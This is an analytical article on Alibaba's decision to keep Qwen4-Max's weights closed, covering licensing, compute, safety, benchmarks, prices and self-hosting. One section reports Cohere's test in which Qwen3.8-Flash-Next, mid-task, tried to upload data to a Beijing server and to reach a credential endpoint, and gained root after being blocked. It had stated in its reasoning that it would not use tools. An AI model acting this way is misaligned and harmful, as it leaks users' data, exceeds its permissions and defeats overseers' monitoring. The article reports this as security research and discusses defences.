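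However, there are few companies to audit. Few customers are likely to run a 2.8-trillion-parameter model themselves, according to analysts cited by Reuters, so most of the revenue passes through a small number of hosts. Most are established businesses that advertise which models they offer, and a large cloud company would have trouble selling K3 in secret.

Moonshot's customers can also use Kimi K3 through hosts that already have agreements. On 30 July, TechNode's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 reaches enterprise users through Fireworks on Microsoft Foundry* (2026) reported that Microsoft Azure customers could use K3 through the host Fireworks AI. The report came nearly four weeks before the news of Moonshot's talks with Microsoft.

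A dispute earlier in the year shows how informal enforcement can be. In March, the coding company Cursor launched a model called Composer 2 without mentioning that it had started from Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5. Cursor confirmed the model's origin after users noticed references to Kimi, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech*. In a statement that Willison (2026) reproduced on 20 March, Moonshot congratulated Cursor instead of objecting, and said that Cursor had access through Fireworks under an authorised commercial partnership.

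The case suggests that companies do make commercial arrangements around open weights, but it does not show that a licence forced Cursor to pay. Comparing the licences for Kimi K3 and the earlier Kimi K2 on 27 July, Willison (2026) noted that K2's required large companies only to display the model's name. The requirement for a separate agreement was new with K3.

Moonshot's sales had grown quickly even before that. Its annual recurring revenue, or what current sales would bring in over a year, passed $100 million in early March, according to CnTechPost's *Kimi maker Moonshot's annual recurring revenue tops $100 million after K2.5 launch* (2026). *China's Moonshot plans IPO in 6 months after AI breakthrough* (2026) reported that the figure reached $200 million in April and $300 million in June. An open-weight developer can evidently build a business, but none of this growth came from the K3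 licence, which did not exist yet. The amounts are also small next to the more than $10 billion a year that Alibaba makes from AI-related products.

There is less evidence about Alibaba's own licence. Reuters reported on 26 August that Alibaba was seeking revenue-sharing agreements with major users of its new model, but no signed deal is publicly known. Hugging Face counted 978 downloads of the Qwen3.8-Max weights in one month, but this is a poor measure of commercial use because a host can serve thousands of customers from a single download.

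Alibaba apparently stopped publishing its best weights on 2 September, when it released the improved Qwen3.8-Max-0902. The licence had taken effect less than three weeks earlier, and large companies rarely agree on a revenue share that fast, so it is doubtful that Alibaba stopped because the licence had earned too little. The early negotiations may have discouraged Alibaba, or it may never have planned to publish more than one version. By mid-November it would have known more, though perhaps still not much about long-term income.

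### Protecting know-how

Keeping the weights closed might also protect what Alibaba learned in building the model, since the code needed to run published weights reveals much of the design. The Qwen model card for Qwen3.8-Max listed 92 layers with 512 experts in each, 11 of which process each token. Competitors would have to guess the corresponding figures for Qwen4-Max.

Protecting the architecture does not explain the closure well. Alibaba had already released an open-weight model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, whose description calls it "an early preview of the architecture used in Qwen4", as quoted by Willison. In December it published the same architecture in the first of the smaller Qwen4 models. Anyone could copy the main ideas, but Alibaba kept secret how it had scaled them up to 2.4 trillion parameters, which is useful to the few companies able to train a model that large.

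Protecting the finished weights is a more plausible motive. A competitor with the weights can skip most of the expensive early training and continue from there. Cursor built Composer 2 this way from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, and a Cursor executive said that only about a quarter of the computing power behind Composer 2 had gone into the original model. A smaller open Qwen4 model gives competitors the design but a much weaker starting point.

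Even with closed weights, a competitor can send questions to the API and train its own model on the answers, a method known as distillation. But Alibaba can monitor its API and limit or ban suspicious accounts, which it can't do once the weights are public. Limiting distillation is still a commercial motive, and it explains why Alibaba treated Qwen4-Max differently from the smaller models better than secrecy about the architecture does. The same motive applied to Qwen3.8-Max, so it cannot explain on its own why Alibaba changed its mind after August.

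### Scarce computing power

The commercial argument for keeping the weights closed depends on Alibaba having enough chips to serve the customers it would otherwise lose to other companies hosting the model. If it lacks the chips, those customers may wait or go elsewhere, and Alibaba would have been better off taking a share of a host's revenue.

After Moonshot released Kimi K2.5, demand quickly used up its API capacity, and some business customers offered tens of millions of dollars in spending commitments and prepayments to get priority, CnTechPost reported. In July, with K3 even more popular, Moonshot stopped accepting new users because it lacked computing power, according to *China's AI firms are winning global attention but not the profit race* (2026). Letting others run K3 on their own chips allowed Moonshot to profit from demand it could not meet, since it could ask them for part of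 the income.

Alibaba has far more computing power, but it does not have plenty to spare. Wu told investors that worldwide demand would exceed supply for the next few years, and the lower growth forecast suggests that the cloud business may be limited more by chips than by customers. When Alibaba uses a chip to run Qwen4-Max, it cannot rent that chip to another AI lab. By this reasoning, Alibaba could have released the model's weights under a stricter licence and earned money from American hosts without using its own chips.

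Alibaba's price cuts, however, suggest that it had capacity available or expected to have it soon. It charges a quarter less for Qwen4-Max than it did for Qwen3.8-Max, on both input and output, and a company that could not serve its existing customers would have little reason to attract more with lower prices. The new model also uses a quarter fewer active parameters, so the saving may have paid for the discount. But Alibaba could have kept the old price and the extra profit, and it chose to compete for more use instead.

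Alibaba's own chips are the most likely source of computing capacity. Wu said that the company's Model Studio service already ran models on them and that designing chips and models together would keep lowering the cost of computing. The next generation, the Zhenwu V900, is due to enter mass production in the first quarter of 2027, with three times the computing performance of the current M890. If these plans succeed, Alibaba will need customers to use the new capacity, and a flagship model that runs only on its cloud would help attract them. If the chips arrive late, Alibaba may have given up licence income to win customers it cannot serve.

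## The safety and security explanation

Some developers keep weights closed because they worry that people would misuse them. This is a serious argument for withholding a powerful model, and Alibaba says it took several safety measures with Qwen4-Max. But it had published the weights of an equally large model in August, three months earlier, and no known statement explains why the risk would have become too high by November.

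### Why a developer might withhold weights

A developer can't recall published weights. If it finds a dangerous flaw in them, it can only publish a better version and hope that people switch. This matters because developers often discover problems late. Anthropic, which keeps its Claude models closed, wrote in an assessment of cybersecurity incidents that it is still hard to identify the most worrying behaviours reliably before release.

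The monitoring that helps a developer limit distillation through its API can also reveal misuse. If someone asks for help breaking into one company's network after another, the developer can notice and close the account. Closed weights make this monitoring possible, but the developer still has to do it.

People who download a model's weights can also undo some of its safety training. Late in training, developers usually teach a model to refuse dangerous requests. Someone with the weights can train it a little further on examples in which it complies, which takes far less computing power than the original training. Few people have the hardware to retrain a model with 2.4 trillion parameters, but one capable group could do it and share the result.

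The security benefit of closing one model depends on which other models are available. In June 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the US, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand (the Five Eyes intelligence alliance) warned that AI was making cyber threats faster, larger and more sophisticated. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, concluded that the agencies no longer think anyone can confine powerful hacking capabilities to well-meaning users. If that is right, withholding Qwen4-Max does little for cybersecurity unless the model is clearly better at attacks than those people can already download.

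### The safety case for publishing weights

Open weights have safety benefits too. Outside researchers can look for hidden flaws in a downloaded model and repeat each other's experiments on exactly the same version. They don't need the developer's permission, and the developer can't cut off their access if it dislikes the results.

Defenders can also use an open-weight model on material they would not send to anyone else. A power company might want a model to search its control software for flaws, but the output would be a list of ways to attack the company. If the company has the weights, it can run the model on its own computers and keep the list private.

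Confidentiality also matters in less dramatic cases. *Concerning behavior from a popular open-weight AI model*, a blog post by the Canadian AI company Cohere, describes a choice facing security chiefs and policymakers. They can use a closed API, which means sending sensitive data to someone else's cloud and trusting the vendor's claim that the model is safe, or they can run an open-weight model on their own hardware. The post challenges the belief that the second option removes the need to trust the vendor, using one of Alibaba's models as its example.

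### Alibaba's safety measures for Qwen4-Max

According to Stan, Alibaba filtered the model's cybersecurity training data. It kept examples of defensive work, such as spotting and patching vulnerabilities, and removed material meant to make the model better at attacks. The company also added safety training to reduce chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

These measures differ in how much they depend on closed weights. Removing data protects against misuse even after a release, because teaching a model a skill it never learned is harder than getting it to stop refusing. Safety training is easier to reverse. If it is the main thing preventing Qwen4-Max from giving useful advice on weapons, Alibaba would have a good reason to keep the weights on its own servers.

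However, removing attack data may not achieve much in cybersecurity. Attackers and defenders both start by finding a flaw, so a model trained to find flaws for defenders has already learned much of what an attacker needs. Someone with the weights could teach it the rest with further training.

Both measures therefore leave some risk that closed weights could reduce. But Alibaba did not present keeping the weights closed as one of the safety measures in its launch post. That counts slightly against the safety explanation, since a company that withholds a model out of caution can usually expect some credit for saying so. Alibaba may not have wanted to suggest to customers that its new product was dangerous, though.

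The measures also describe what went into training but provide little information about the resulting model. To judge the remaining risk, outsiders would need to know how often Qwen4-Max completes realistic attack tasks, how that compares with Qwen3.8-Max, and how much the results change when someone retrains the model to misbehave.

### Cohere's test of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next

On 26 October 2026, three weeks before the launch of Qwen4-Max, Cohere reported that the open model Qwen3.8-Flash-Next had tried to send a file to a server in Beijing. Alibaba had released the model in August as a preview of the Qwen4 architecture, and people had downloaded it from Hugging Face more than three million times, according to Cornelißen's *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next* (2026).

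Cohere was running the model through CTI-REALM, a Microsoft benchmark that tests AI agents on the work of a security analyst. The task was to write a rule for detecting malicious code that an attacker downloads into a temporary folder and runs. Constantin (2026) reports in *Cohere says Alibaba’s Qwen3.8 tried to upload a file to Beijing* that the model instead listed the files in a temporary folder, checked which file-transfer tools the machine had and read the settings for looking up internet addresses. It then tried to upload a test string to an Alibaba Cloud storage bucket in Beijing and checked whether the upload had worked.

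The upload failed because Cohere was using a sandbox, an isolated test environment with no outside connection. Cohere said the request would have reached the server from a developer's laptop with normal network access. Just before the attempt, the model had written in its reasoning that it would not use any tools. *加國 Cohere 揭露：阿里巴巴 AI 模型曾嘗試連線北京伺服器 引發資安疑慮* (林, 2026) reports that Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, found this contradiction the most troubling part because it means that monitoring the model's reasoning would not have prevented the attempt.

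Cohere saw the behaviour in fewer than one in 100,000 calls, and when it reran the same prompt from a clean start, the model wrote a correct detection rule. At that rate, a service handling 10 million agent actions a week could see up to 100 such attempts, assuming ordinary work triggers the behaviour as often as Cohere's tests did.

To look for the trigger, Cohere gave the model the beginning of its own command and sampled hundreds of continuations. In 23% to 36% of them, the model tried to contact 169.254.169.254, the address where servers on several large clouds get their temporary access keys. Cohere interpreted this as an attempt to grab credentials, though the sandbox contained no real ones.

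When Cohere added the option that saves a download to disk, the share of continuations containing a web address rose from 4% to 92%. Hosts on Cohere's watchlist rose from 0.5% to 23%, and the most common was an Alibaba file-relay service. In another offline test, the model tried to create a disk in memory without administrator rights. When the system blocked this, the model used a Linux trick to gain a form of administrator (root) status.

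These percentages measure how the model finishes a suspicious command that Cohere had already started, not how often it would start one itself. A command that saves a download also needs an address to download from, so the increase in addresses is unsurprising. If both sets of figures count all continuations, hosts on the watchlist made up about an eighth of the addresses before the change and a quarter after it. Most of the jump came from the model writing more addresses of any kind, but that doesn't explain why the watchlist's share doubled.

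Cohere could not tell whether the behaviour was deliberate. It could also have been left over from training, for example from data that Alibaba had failed to remove, according to Reuters' *Alibaba AI model secretly tried to reach Beijing server in test* (2026). Developers train agents on simulated computers, where the model practises tasks thousands of times. If Alibaba's simulated computers saved their results to Alibaba's own storage, the model could have learned to do the same. Sending a harmless test string and then checking that it arrived looks more like a routine connection test than theft. Even if accidental, the behaviour could still send real data to the wrong place.

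Cohere had a commercial interest in the result. It sells its own models to businesses and governments as a "sovereign" alternative, and Reuters noted that it competes with open-weight models such as Qwen. That is a reason to examine the findings carefully. Other researchers can rerun the tests without relying on either company because the weights are public.

Alibaba is not known to have responded to the findings. It was not immediately available when Reuters asked for comment outside business hours, and by 27 October it had not replied to VentureBeat or The Register, Cornelißen reported.

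### Why closed weights do not solve this problem

The Cohere case supports keeping Qwen4-Max closed in one respect. If Alibaba found the cause of the behaviour, it could fix an API model for every customer at once, while the three million downloads of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next would remain unchanged.

An API-only model is worse for anyone worried about data reaching Alibaba. Cohere's concern was that a self-hosted model might occasionally send Alibaba data without permission. A customer of the Qwen4-Max API sends Alibaba every prompt and document that the model needs to read. The risk is different because the customer agrees to the transfer and chooses what to include, but Alibaba receives far more data.

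Customers may be able to choose where their data is stored. In documentation from early 2026, before Qwen4-Max, Alibaba Cloud listed a mainland China mode that stores data in Beijing and a US mode that stores it in Virginia. Choosing Virginia may satisfy a rule that data must stay in a particular country, but it will not reassure a customer worried about Alibaba itself, since Alibaba runs the service in both places.

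Closed weights do not prevent unwanted uploads either. When a customer uses an API model as an agent, the model runs on the developer's servers, but the commands it writes often run on the customer's machines. An agent built on Qwen4-Max could therefore write the same upload command that Cohere saw, and the customer's computer would run it.

Self-hosters can also protect themselves by disconnecting the model from the internet completely, as Cohere did, because it will still work offline. API customers have to keep at least their connection to Alibaba open. Both groups can use the precautions that 林 attributes to OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security guidance: giving agents narrow permissions, having a person supervise important actions, and allowing network traffic only to approved destinations. These controls work from outside the model, so they do not depend on knowing why it misbehaves.

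### Whether Alibaba's releases fit a safety policy

The August release of Qwen3.8-Max is the biggest problem for the safety explanation. Alibaba presented it as a model that could work alone for long periods. In one demonstration, it ran for about 16 days and built a working software project without human intervention, according to *阿里正式发布Qwen3.8 其中最大尺寸模型Qwen3.8-Max预计下周开源* (祝, 2026). A company worried about giving strangers powerful models would have had reason to hesitate over releasing Qwen3.8-Max too.

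Parameter counts are a poor guide to danger, so Qwen4-Max could be riskier than Qwen3.8-Max despite being the same size. But Stan describes the safety measures as "changes" that followed scrutiny of earlier models. If they were new in Qwen4-Max, Alibaba withheld the weights of the model with more safeguards after releasing those of Qwen3.8-Max, which had fewer. As a safety decision, that would make sense only if the added danger of Qwen4-Max outweighed its added safeguards.

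The Cohere report is unlikely to have prompted the decision. Alibaba opened its preview of Qwen4-Max 16 days after the report, which was enough time to change a release plan but probably not enough to filter the training data and retrain a model of this size. Alibaba had also released the September update of Qwen3.8-Max, with no known download of the weights, nearly eight weeks before the report.

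Alibaba's release of the weights of a smaller Qwen4 model on 4 December provides little evidence for or against the safety explanation. The model has 35 billion parameters, and a developer with a sincere safety policy could easily decide that a model of that size was safe to publish while the flagship was not. A developer that wanted to give away a sample and charge for its best model would have made the same choice.

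A published capability threshold would help distinguish these motives. Suppose Alibaba said it would withhold the weights of any model that could complete at least half of a set of simulated network break-ins after experts had tried to remove its safety training. If Qwen3.8-Max completed a third of them and Qwen4-Max two thirds, the rule would justify both decisions. If both models completed two thirds, releasing Qwen3.8-Max in August would have broken the rule. If both completed a third, safety would give no reason to withhold Qwen4-Max.

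The results would be more convincing if outside evaluators ran the tests and compared Qwen4-Max with models that anyone can already download. Alibaba could give the evaluators the weights under a confidentiality agreement, which would allow thorough testing without a public release.

A threshold announced now would still be open to suspicion, because Alibaba could choose one that fit what it had already done. The rule would be properly tested only when it conflicted with Alibaba's commercial interests. Alibaba might have to publish a flagship that fell below the threshold even though it could earn more by selling access, or keep a riskier one closed while a rival attracted developers with an open release.

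## How Qwen4-Max compares with rivals that can be downloaded

How much people lose by not having Qwen4-Max's weights depends on what they can download instead. When Alibaba launched the model, the strongest open-weight alternative was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights had been public for twelve days. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes that model as a successor to Kimi K3 that differs mainly in its later training. Moonshot gave it substantially more reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and is trained to reinforce whatever led to success.

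Kimi K3.1 Pro matches or beats Qwen4-Max on most tasks with comparable results. Qwen4-Max is cheaper to use, and its best results are in web pages, slides and spreadsheets.

### Alibaba's own results

Alibaba published results for Qwen4-Max on 16 benchmarks. According to *Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델*, it came first on four. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra or Kimi K3.1 led the other 12. That is a modest result, given that developers choose which benchmarks to publish.

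Stan relays scores on two coding tests from Alibaba's charts. On DeepSWE v1.1, a software engineering test, Qwen4-Max scored 75.7 and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 74.2. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which has agents complete realistic tasks in a terminal (a text window for typing commands), Qwen4-Max scored 48.5, Opus 5.5 scored 59.6 and Kimi K3.1 scored 67.2. Qwen4-Max's 1.5-point lead over Opus 5.5 on DeepSWE may be noise, but its deficit of almost 19 points to Kimi K3.1 on Terminal-Bench is hard to explain as noise.

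These scores don't fit well with Alibaba's claim at the launch that Qwen4-Max had scored near the top of coding benchmarks and outperformed Claude Fable 5.1 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, as reported in the Bloomberg story in Deccan Chronicle. The chart lists K3.1 rather than K3.1 Pro, and they may not be the same model. But according to Maier, Moonshot reported 65.7% for K3.1 Pro on Terminal-Bench, so Qwen4-Max is well behind on that benchmark even if the models are different, unless the two companies ran the test very differently.

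Alibaba's claim may rest on other tests. 一水 (2026), in *Qwen4-Max首批实测，能力第一梯队成本暴砍67%*, reports that Qwen4-Max ranked sixth for web development on Code Arena with 1750 points, just above Claude Fable 5.1. Qwen3.8-Max-0902 led that ranking in September with 1691 points. Qwen4-Max ranks lower despite its higher score because rivals also improved.

Alibaba also tested a version of Qwen4-Max that had not yet been trained to follow instructions and complete tasks. It measured bits per byte, the average amount of information a model needs to predict one byte of text, where lower is better. Qwen4-Max needed about 5% to 13% fewer bits than Qwen3.8-Max across four subject areas, and had the lowest figures of the five models compared, including Kimi K3.1 Pro.

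This suggests that Qwen4-Max is a strong starting point for further training, which is what a competitor would want from the weights. However, the chart labels the Qwen and DeepSeek entries as base models, but not Kimi's. If Alibaba compared its base model with a finished Kimi model, the test favoured Qwen, because later training usually makes a model slightly worse at predicting ordinary text.

### Independent results

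The broadest independent comparison is the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. Version 5 combines nine tests across four equally weighted areas, which are office work, coding, science, and general knowledge and reasoning (Artificial Analysis, 2026). The table combines results from the launch of version 5 in late October with results from mid-November, and small revisions in between may have moved scores by a point or so.

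| Model | Developer | Weights | Score on version 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | Closed | 65 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | Closed | 59 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | Closed | 57 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | Open | 46 |
| Qwen4-Max | Alibaba | Closed | 43 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Anthropic | Closed | 36 |
| Qwen3.8-Max-0902 | Alibaba | No known release | 34 |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai | Open | 32 |
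| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | DeepSeek | Open | 32 |

TecStudio's *Qwen4-Max fica 3 pontos atrás do Kimi K3.1 Pro em índice* (2026) puts Qwen4-Max 22 points below the index's top score and three below Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the public can download. Alibaba's decision still withheld a model that scores 11 points higher than GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the leading released open-weight models until Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights. If Alibaba had also released Qwen4-Max, people could have downloaded two models that score well above the rest.

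Qwen4-Max compares more favorably on another index, the Vals Index, where it placed 11th with 63.2% accuracy. TecStudio reports that this was the best position of any Chinese model. Indexes weight tasks differently, and a three-point difference on one of them is not enough to show which of two models is better.

The differences between models are smaller in user votes than in the tests. In Arena's blind comparisons for the week of 16 to 22 November, Kimi K3 had 1488 points on the overall board, Qwen3.8-Max 1484 and Kimi K3.1 Pro 1482, according to 凤凰网. Claude Fable 5.2 had 1503, so it would be expected to win about 52% of comparisons with Kimi K3. On the separate board for agents, Qwen4-Max debuted in 18th place.

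The votes depend largely on style, because many of the questions people ask a chatbot are easy enough for all of these models. Several good models for everyday conversation can be downloaded, but the gap on the index matters more for difficult research tasks.

### Why older index scores cannot be compared

Qwen4-Max's score of 43 on the Intelligence Index is not directly comparable with the August scores for Alibaba's previous flagship, Qwen3.8-Max, which come from an earlier version of the index with different and easier tests. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* gives the older model's score as 58, while The Decoder's *Qwen3.8 Max catches Claude Opus 4.8 but Kimi K3 still scores higher* gives 56.

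The effect of the change is easiest to see in Kimi K3.1 Pro. On 23 October, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) gave its score as 55, compared with 58 for Claude Opus 5.5. Four days later, Artificial Analysis launched version 5, in which Opus 5.5 still scored 58 but the same Kimi model scored 46.

Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 Max (0902)* gives Qwen3.8-Max a score of 34 on the current version, nine points below its successor, Qwen4-Max. That score is for the September update, which people cannot download. The downloadable August weights came before the extra training and handle only text, so they would probably score no higher than 34. That would put Alibaba's best downloadable model at least nine points behind the one its API customers can use.

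The gap between Kimi and Opus widened partly because 60% of version 5 depends on private questions or hidden answers. Public questions can end up in training data, which inflates the scores of models that have seen them. *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线*, by 杨 (2026), also points to the greater weight on practical agent tasks, so memorised questions may not explain the whole change.

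*How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of about 110 results from 17 benchmarks, found that open models were roughly four to six months behind closed ones on public benchmarks but eight to ten months behind on private ones.

Even the private tests have exceptions. FrontierCode 2.0, from the coding company Cognition, has 132 tasks from real software projects and grades each change on whether the project's maintainers would accept it. Yang reports that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 28% and Kimi K3.1 Pro 25.5%, while Google's closed Gemini 4 Argon scored 25.7%.

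### How far open models trail

A gap in points is hard to interpret, so some researchers convert it into time. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) used the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, a separate scale designed for comparing models over time. For each open-weight model, Raschka found the date when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score.

On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models with 337 points. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, had 323 points and was 177 days behind. Claude Fable 5.2 led all models with 368.

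The lag grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open-weight model. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. The estimate also leaves out unreleased models, and Raschka notes that labs may have reached these scores earlier in private. It is not a forecast of when an open-weight model will match Fable 5.2.

The research group Epoch AI looked at a longer period and found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. This is similar to Raschka's result and gives it some support, because Epoch used its own index.

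Publishing Qwen4-Max's weights would probably not have changed Raschka's estimate, which depends on the best open-weight model. Qwen4-Max scores below Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro on the Intelligence Index. Alibaba's decision would have mattered much more if Moonshot had also kept its weights closed.

### What the models cost to use

Qwen4-Max has a clearer advantage in price. The table shows the cost of one million input tokens and 100,000 output tokens at list prices, with no discount for cached text. Willison gives the price of Kimi K3.1 Pro and describes it as half that of Claude Opus 5.5.

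| Model | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens | Total bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen4-Max | $1.50 | $4.50 | $1.95 |
| Qwen3.8-Max at launch | $2.00 | $6.00 | $2.60 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | $2.00 | $10.00 | $3.00 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4.00 | $20.00 | $6.00 |

Qwen4-Max's price is 25% lower than its predecessor's. Running Alibaba's Work360 test cost 62% less, because Qwen4-Max also used fewer tokens and cached text became cheaper. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, the model used 49% fewer tokens than its predecessor, according to *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max with training, attention optimizations* (Deutscher, 2026).

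Artificial Analysis found a cost saving similar to the one Alibaba reported in its own tests. According to 一水, the average task cost $3.27 with Qwen4-Max, 67% less than the $10.02 it cost with Qwen3.8-Max. Average output fell from about 171,000 tokens per task to 105,000.

Shorter output accounts for little of that saving, however. At list prices, output cost about $1.03 per task on the old model and 47 cents on the new one, a difference of 56 cents out of $6.75. Most of the money went on input. Over the whole index, Qwen3.8-Max processed nearly 100 input tokens for each one it generated (14.6 billion against 151 million), because an agent rereads its history at every step. The 70% price cut on cached input, to 7.5 cents per million tokens, therefore matters more than the cuts in the table.

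The sample bill is 35% lower for Qwen4-Max than for Kimi K3.1 Pro, but the average task in the index cost only 11% less, at $3.27 against $3.68. Kimi K3.1 Pro also has a slightly higher score, and other companies can host it.

### Which tasks have an open substitute

Kimi K3.1 Pro appears to be considerably better than Qwen4-Max for agents that write code and run commands in a terminal, even according to Alibaba's figures. For a broad mix of office, coding and scientific work, the two are close enough that a buyer should test both on their own tasks.

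The case is weaker for slides and spreadsheets. 一水 reports that Qwen4-Max came fourth for slides and fifth for spreadsheets on DesignArena, another site that ranks models. Its spreadsheet rating was 379 points higher than Qwen3.7-Max's. On the usual Elo scale, Qwen4-Max would therefore win about 90% of comparisons between the two. Kimi K3.1 Pro may also do this work well, but its score on a general index is not good evidence of that.

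Security teams that want a model to write working exploits to test their own defences may find neither Kimi K3.1 Pro nor Qwen4-Max ideal. According to Maier, Moonshot deliberately reduced that ability in Kimi K3.1 Pro before releasing the weights. Alibaba removed attack material from Qwen4-Max's training data.

Few people can run Kimi K3.1 Pro themselves as a substitute for Qwen4-Max, because it is so large. Moonshot describes it as a "3T-class" model, meaning roughly three trillion parameters. Qwen4-Max has about 2.7 trillion, including its lookup table, so most people who cannot run Kimi K3.1 Pro could not have run Qwen4-Max either.

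## What people who run models themselves lose

People with a single computer lose very little from Alibaba's decision to keep Qwen4-Max closed, because almost none of them could have run it at a useful speed. Organisations with their own data-centre servers lose more, as do customers of third-party hosts, who can use a very large open model without owning any hardware.

### What an inference engine does

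An inference engine loads a model's weights into memory, splits the user's text into tokens and does the model's calculations layer by layer to get a probability for every possible next token. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculations. It needs both the weights and code for the model's architecture, which specifies what each block of weights is for and the order in which to use them.

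Individuals typically use llama.cpp, which runs compressed models on ordinary computers, or Ollama, which downloads and starts a model with one command. Organisations and hosts typically use vLLM or SGLang. These engines spread a model over many GPUs, the processors that do most AI computation, and handle requests from many users at the same time.

Qwen3.8-Max ran on vLLM from the first day because it reused the Qwen3.5 architecture, which vLLM already supported (vLLM, 2026). Qwen4-Max would have needed more work. It has a new attention design, and it widens the path that carries information between layers into four parallel branches, with gates that control what each layer reads from and writes to them, according to *Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델*. Engine developers have reason to support this architecture anyway, because the small open model Qwen4-35B-A3B also uses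 it. If Alibaba published the Max weights later, software would probably not be the main obstacle to running the model.

### The memory needed

Developers often shrink a model through quantization, which means storing each weight with fewer bits. At 4 bits (half a byte) each, 2.4 trillion weights take up about 1.2 terabytes. A high-end consumer graphics card has 24 gigabytes of memory, so the weights alone would fill fifty cards.

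Qwen4-Max also has a 328-billion-parameter lookup table, which brings the total to about 1.36 TB, or 57 cards. The table could perhaps be kept in the computer's ordinary memory, which is cheaper. vLLM's guide to Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, the open preview of the Qwen4 architecture, describes this setup, with a minimum of 51 GB of ordinary memory.

The 71 billion active parameters take up only about 36 GB at 4 bits, but the inference engine must also keep the remaining parameters accessible.

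Qwen3.8-Max, which has open weights, is a practical example. The table lists file sizes and GPU counts from vLLM's guide to Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B, with the sizes converted to decimal terabytes. The H200 and the newer B300 are NVIDIA data-centre GPUs.

| Version | Size of weights | B300 GPUs needed | H200 GPUs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 4.89 TB | 24 | 48 |
| 8-bit | 2.50 TB | 16 | 32 |
| 4-bit | 1.45 TB | 8 | 16 |
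| 4-bit, with a quarter of the experts removed | 1.14 TB | 8 | 16 |

The 4-bit file is larger than the simple estimate, partly because only selected layers are in 4-bit form. Quantization did little visible harm. On two sets of maths problems, the 4-bit version scored slightly higher than the 8-bit one, probably by chance. These tests are weaker evidence about long agent tasks, where a small early error can spoil every later step.

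The engine also needs working memory for each conversation. In one test, about 75 GB of this memory was enough for 25 simultaneous requests at the full context of 262,144 tokens, or 506 requests of about 9,000 tokens each.

Organisations have run Qwen3.8-Max on several kinds of hardware. HKU SPACE's *Deploying Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B on Amazon SageMaker HyperPod with vLLM* describes running it on one rented Amazon machine with eight NVIDIA B300s. The cloud company Hyperstack used 64 of NVIDIA's older H100s for the 8-bit version. vLLM's documentation lists two tested 64-processor set-ups for Huawei's Atlas servers, so organisations that cannot buy NVIDIA's chips also have an option.

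### What one person can run

Software can get around the memory limit, though slowly, by leaving the experts on the computer's solid-state drive and reading only the ones each token needs. In March, Willison (2026) reported that Dan Woods had run Qwen3.5-397B-A17B this way with 48 GB of memory. Another developer had run Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, which has a trillion parameters, on a MacBook with 96 GB.

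Qwen4-Max has more than twice as many active parameters as Kimi K2.5. A drive that reads 7 GB a second would take about five seconds to read the 36 GB of weights needed for each token. In Artificial Analysis's tests, the model wrote about 105,000 tokens per task, which would take six days at that speed. Keeping the most used experts in memory could save time, but even if that made the model ten times faster, each task would still take more than half a day.

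People with one computer generally use models about a hundredth of the size. *Qwen 3.8 27B is excellent, but it defaults to wildly overthinking things* (Willison, 2026) describes running a 17 GB version of the model on a MacBook Pro with 128 GB of memory and on a small NVIDIA desktop machine. One drawing of a pelican on a bicycle still took 21 minutes, because by default the model reasoned for more than 22,000 tokens before answering.

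In an April forum discussion of Alibaba Cloud's Qwen3.6-Max-Preview, one user with a 24 GB graphics card and 32 GB of ordinary memory could not run a 31-billion-parameter model because everyday applications were already using too much of the memory.

Small models can still be worth running. Ellis (2026), in *Local Qwen isn't a worse Opus, it's a different tool*, wrote that a professional graphics card running Qwen for a small software company paid for itself within two or three months. But Ellis did not trust the model to work unsupervised, because it sometimes got stuck in endless loops or made things up, especially when quantized to fit a consumer card.

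### When running a large model pays

An organisation with eight B300s could probably have run a 4-bit Qwen4-Max, since its weights would need about as much memory as those of Qwen3.8-Max. Whether that would have been cheaper than Alibaba's API depends mostly on how busy the machine is.

vLLM's guide to Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B reports speeds for the 4-bit version on eight GPUs, with requests of about 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens. The last column below adds an assumption, that each GPU costs $6 an hour to rent.

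| Requests at once | Output tokens per second, per user | Input and output tokens per second, per GPU | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 101 | 108 | $15.43 |
| 32 | 42 | 1,338 | $1.25 |
| 64 | 27 | 1,715 | $0.97 |
| 128 | 18 | 2,170 | $0.77 |

At Alibaba's list prices, the same mix of tokens costs $2.44 per million on Qwen3.8-Max and $1.83 on Qwen4-Max, before any discount for cached text. An organisation can beat those prices by running its own machine if it keeps the machine busy all day, but with only occasional requests it would pay several times as much as an API customer, because eight GPUs at $6 an hour each cost about $420,000 a year even when idle.

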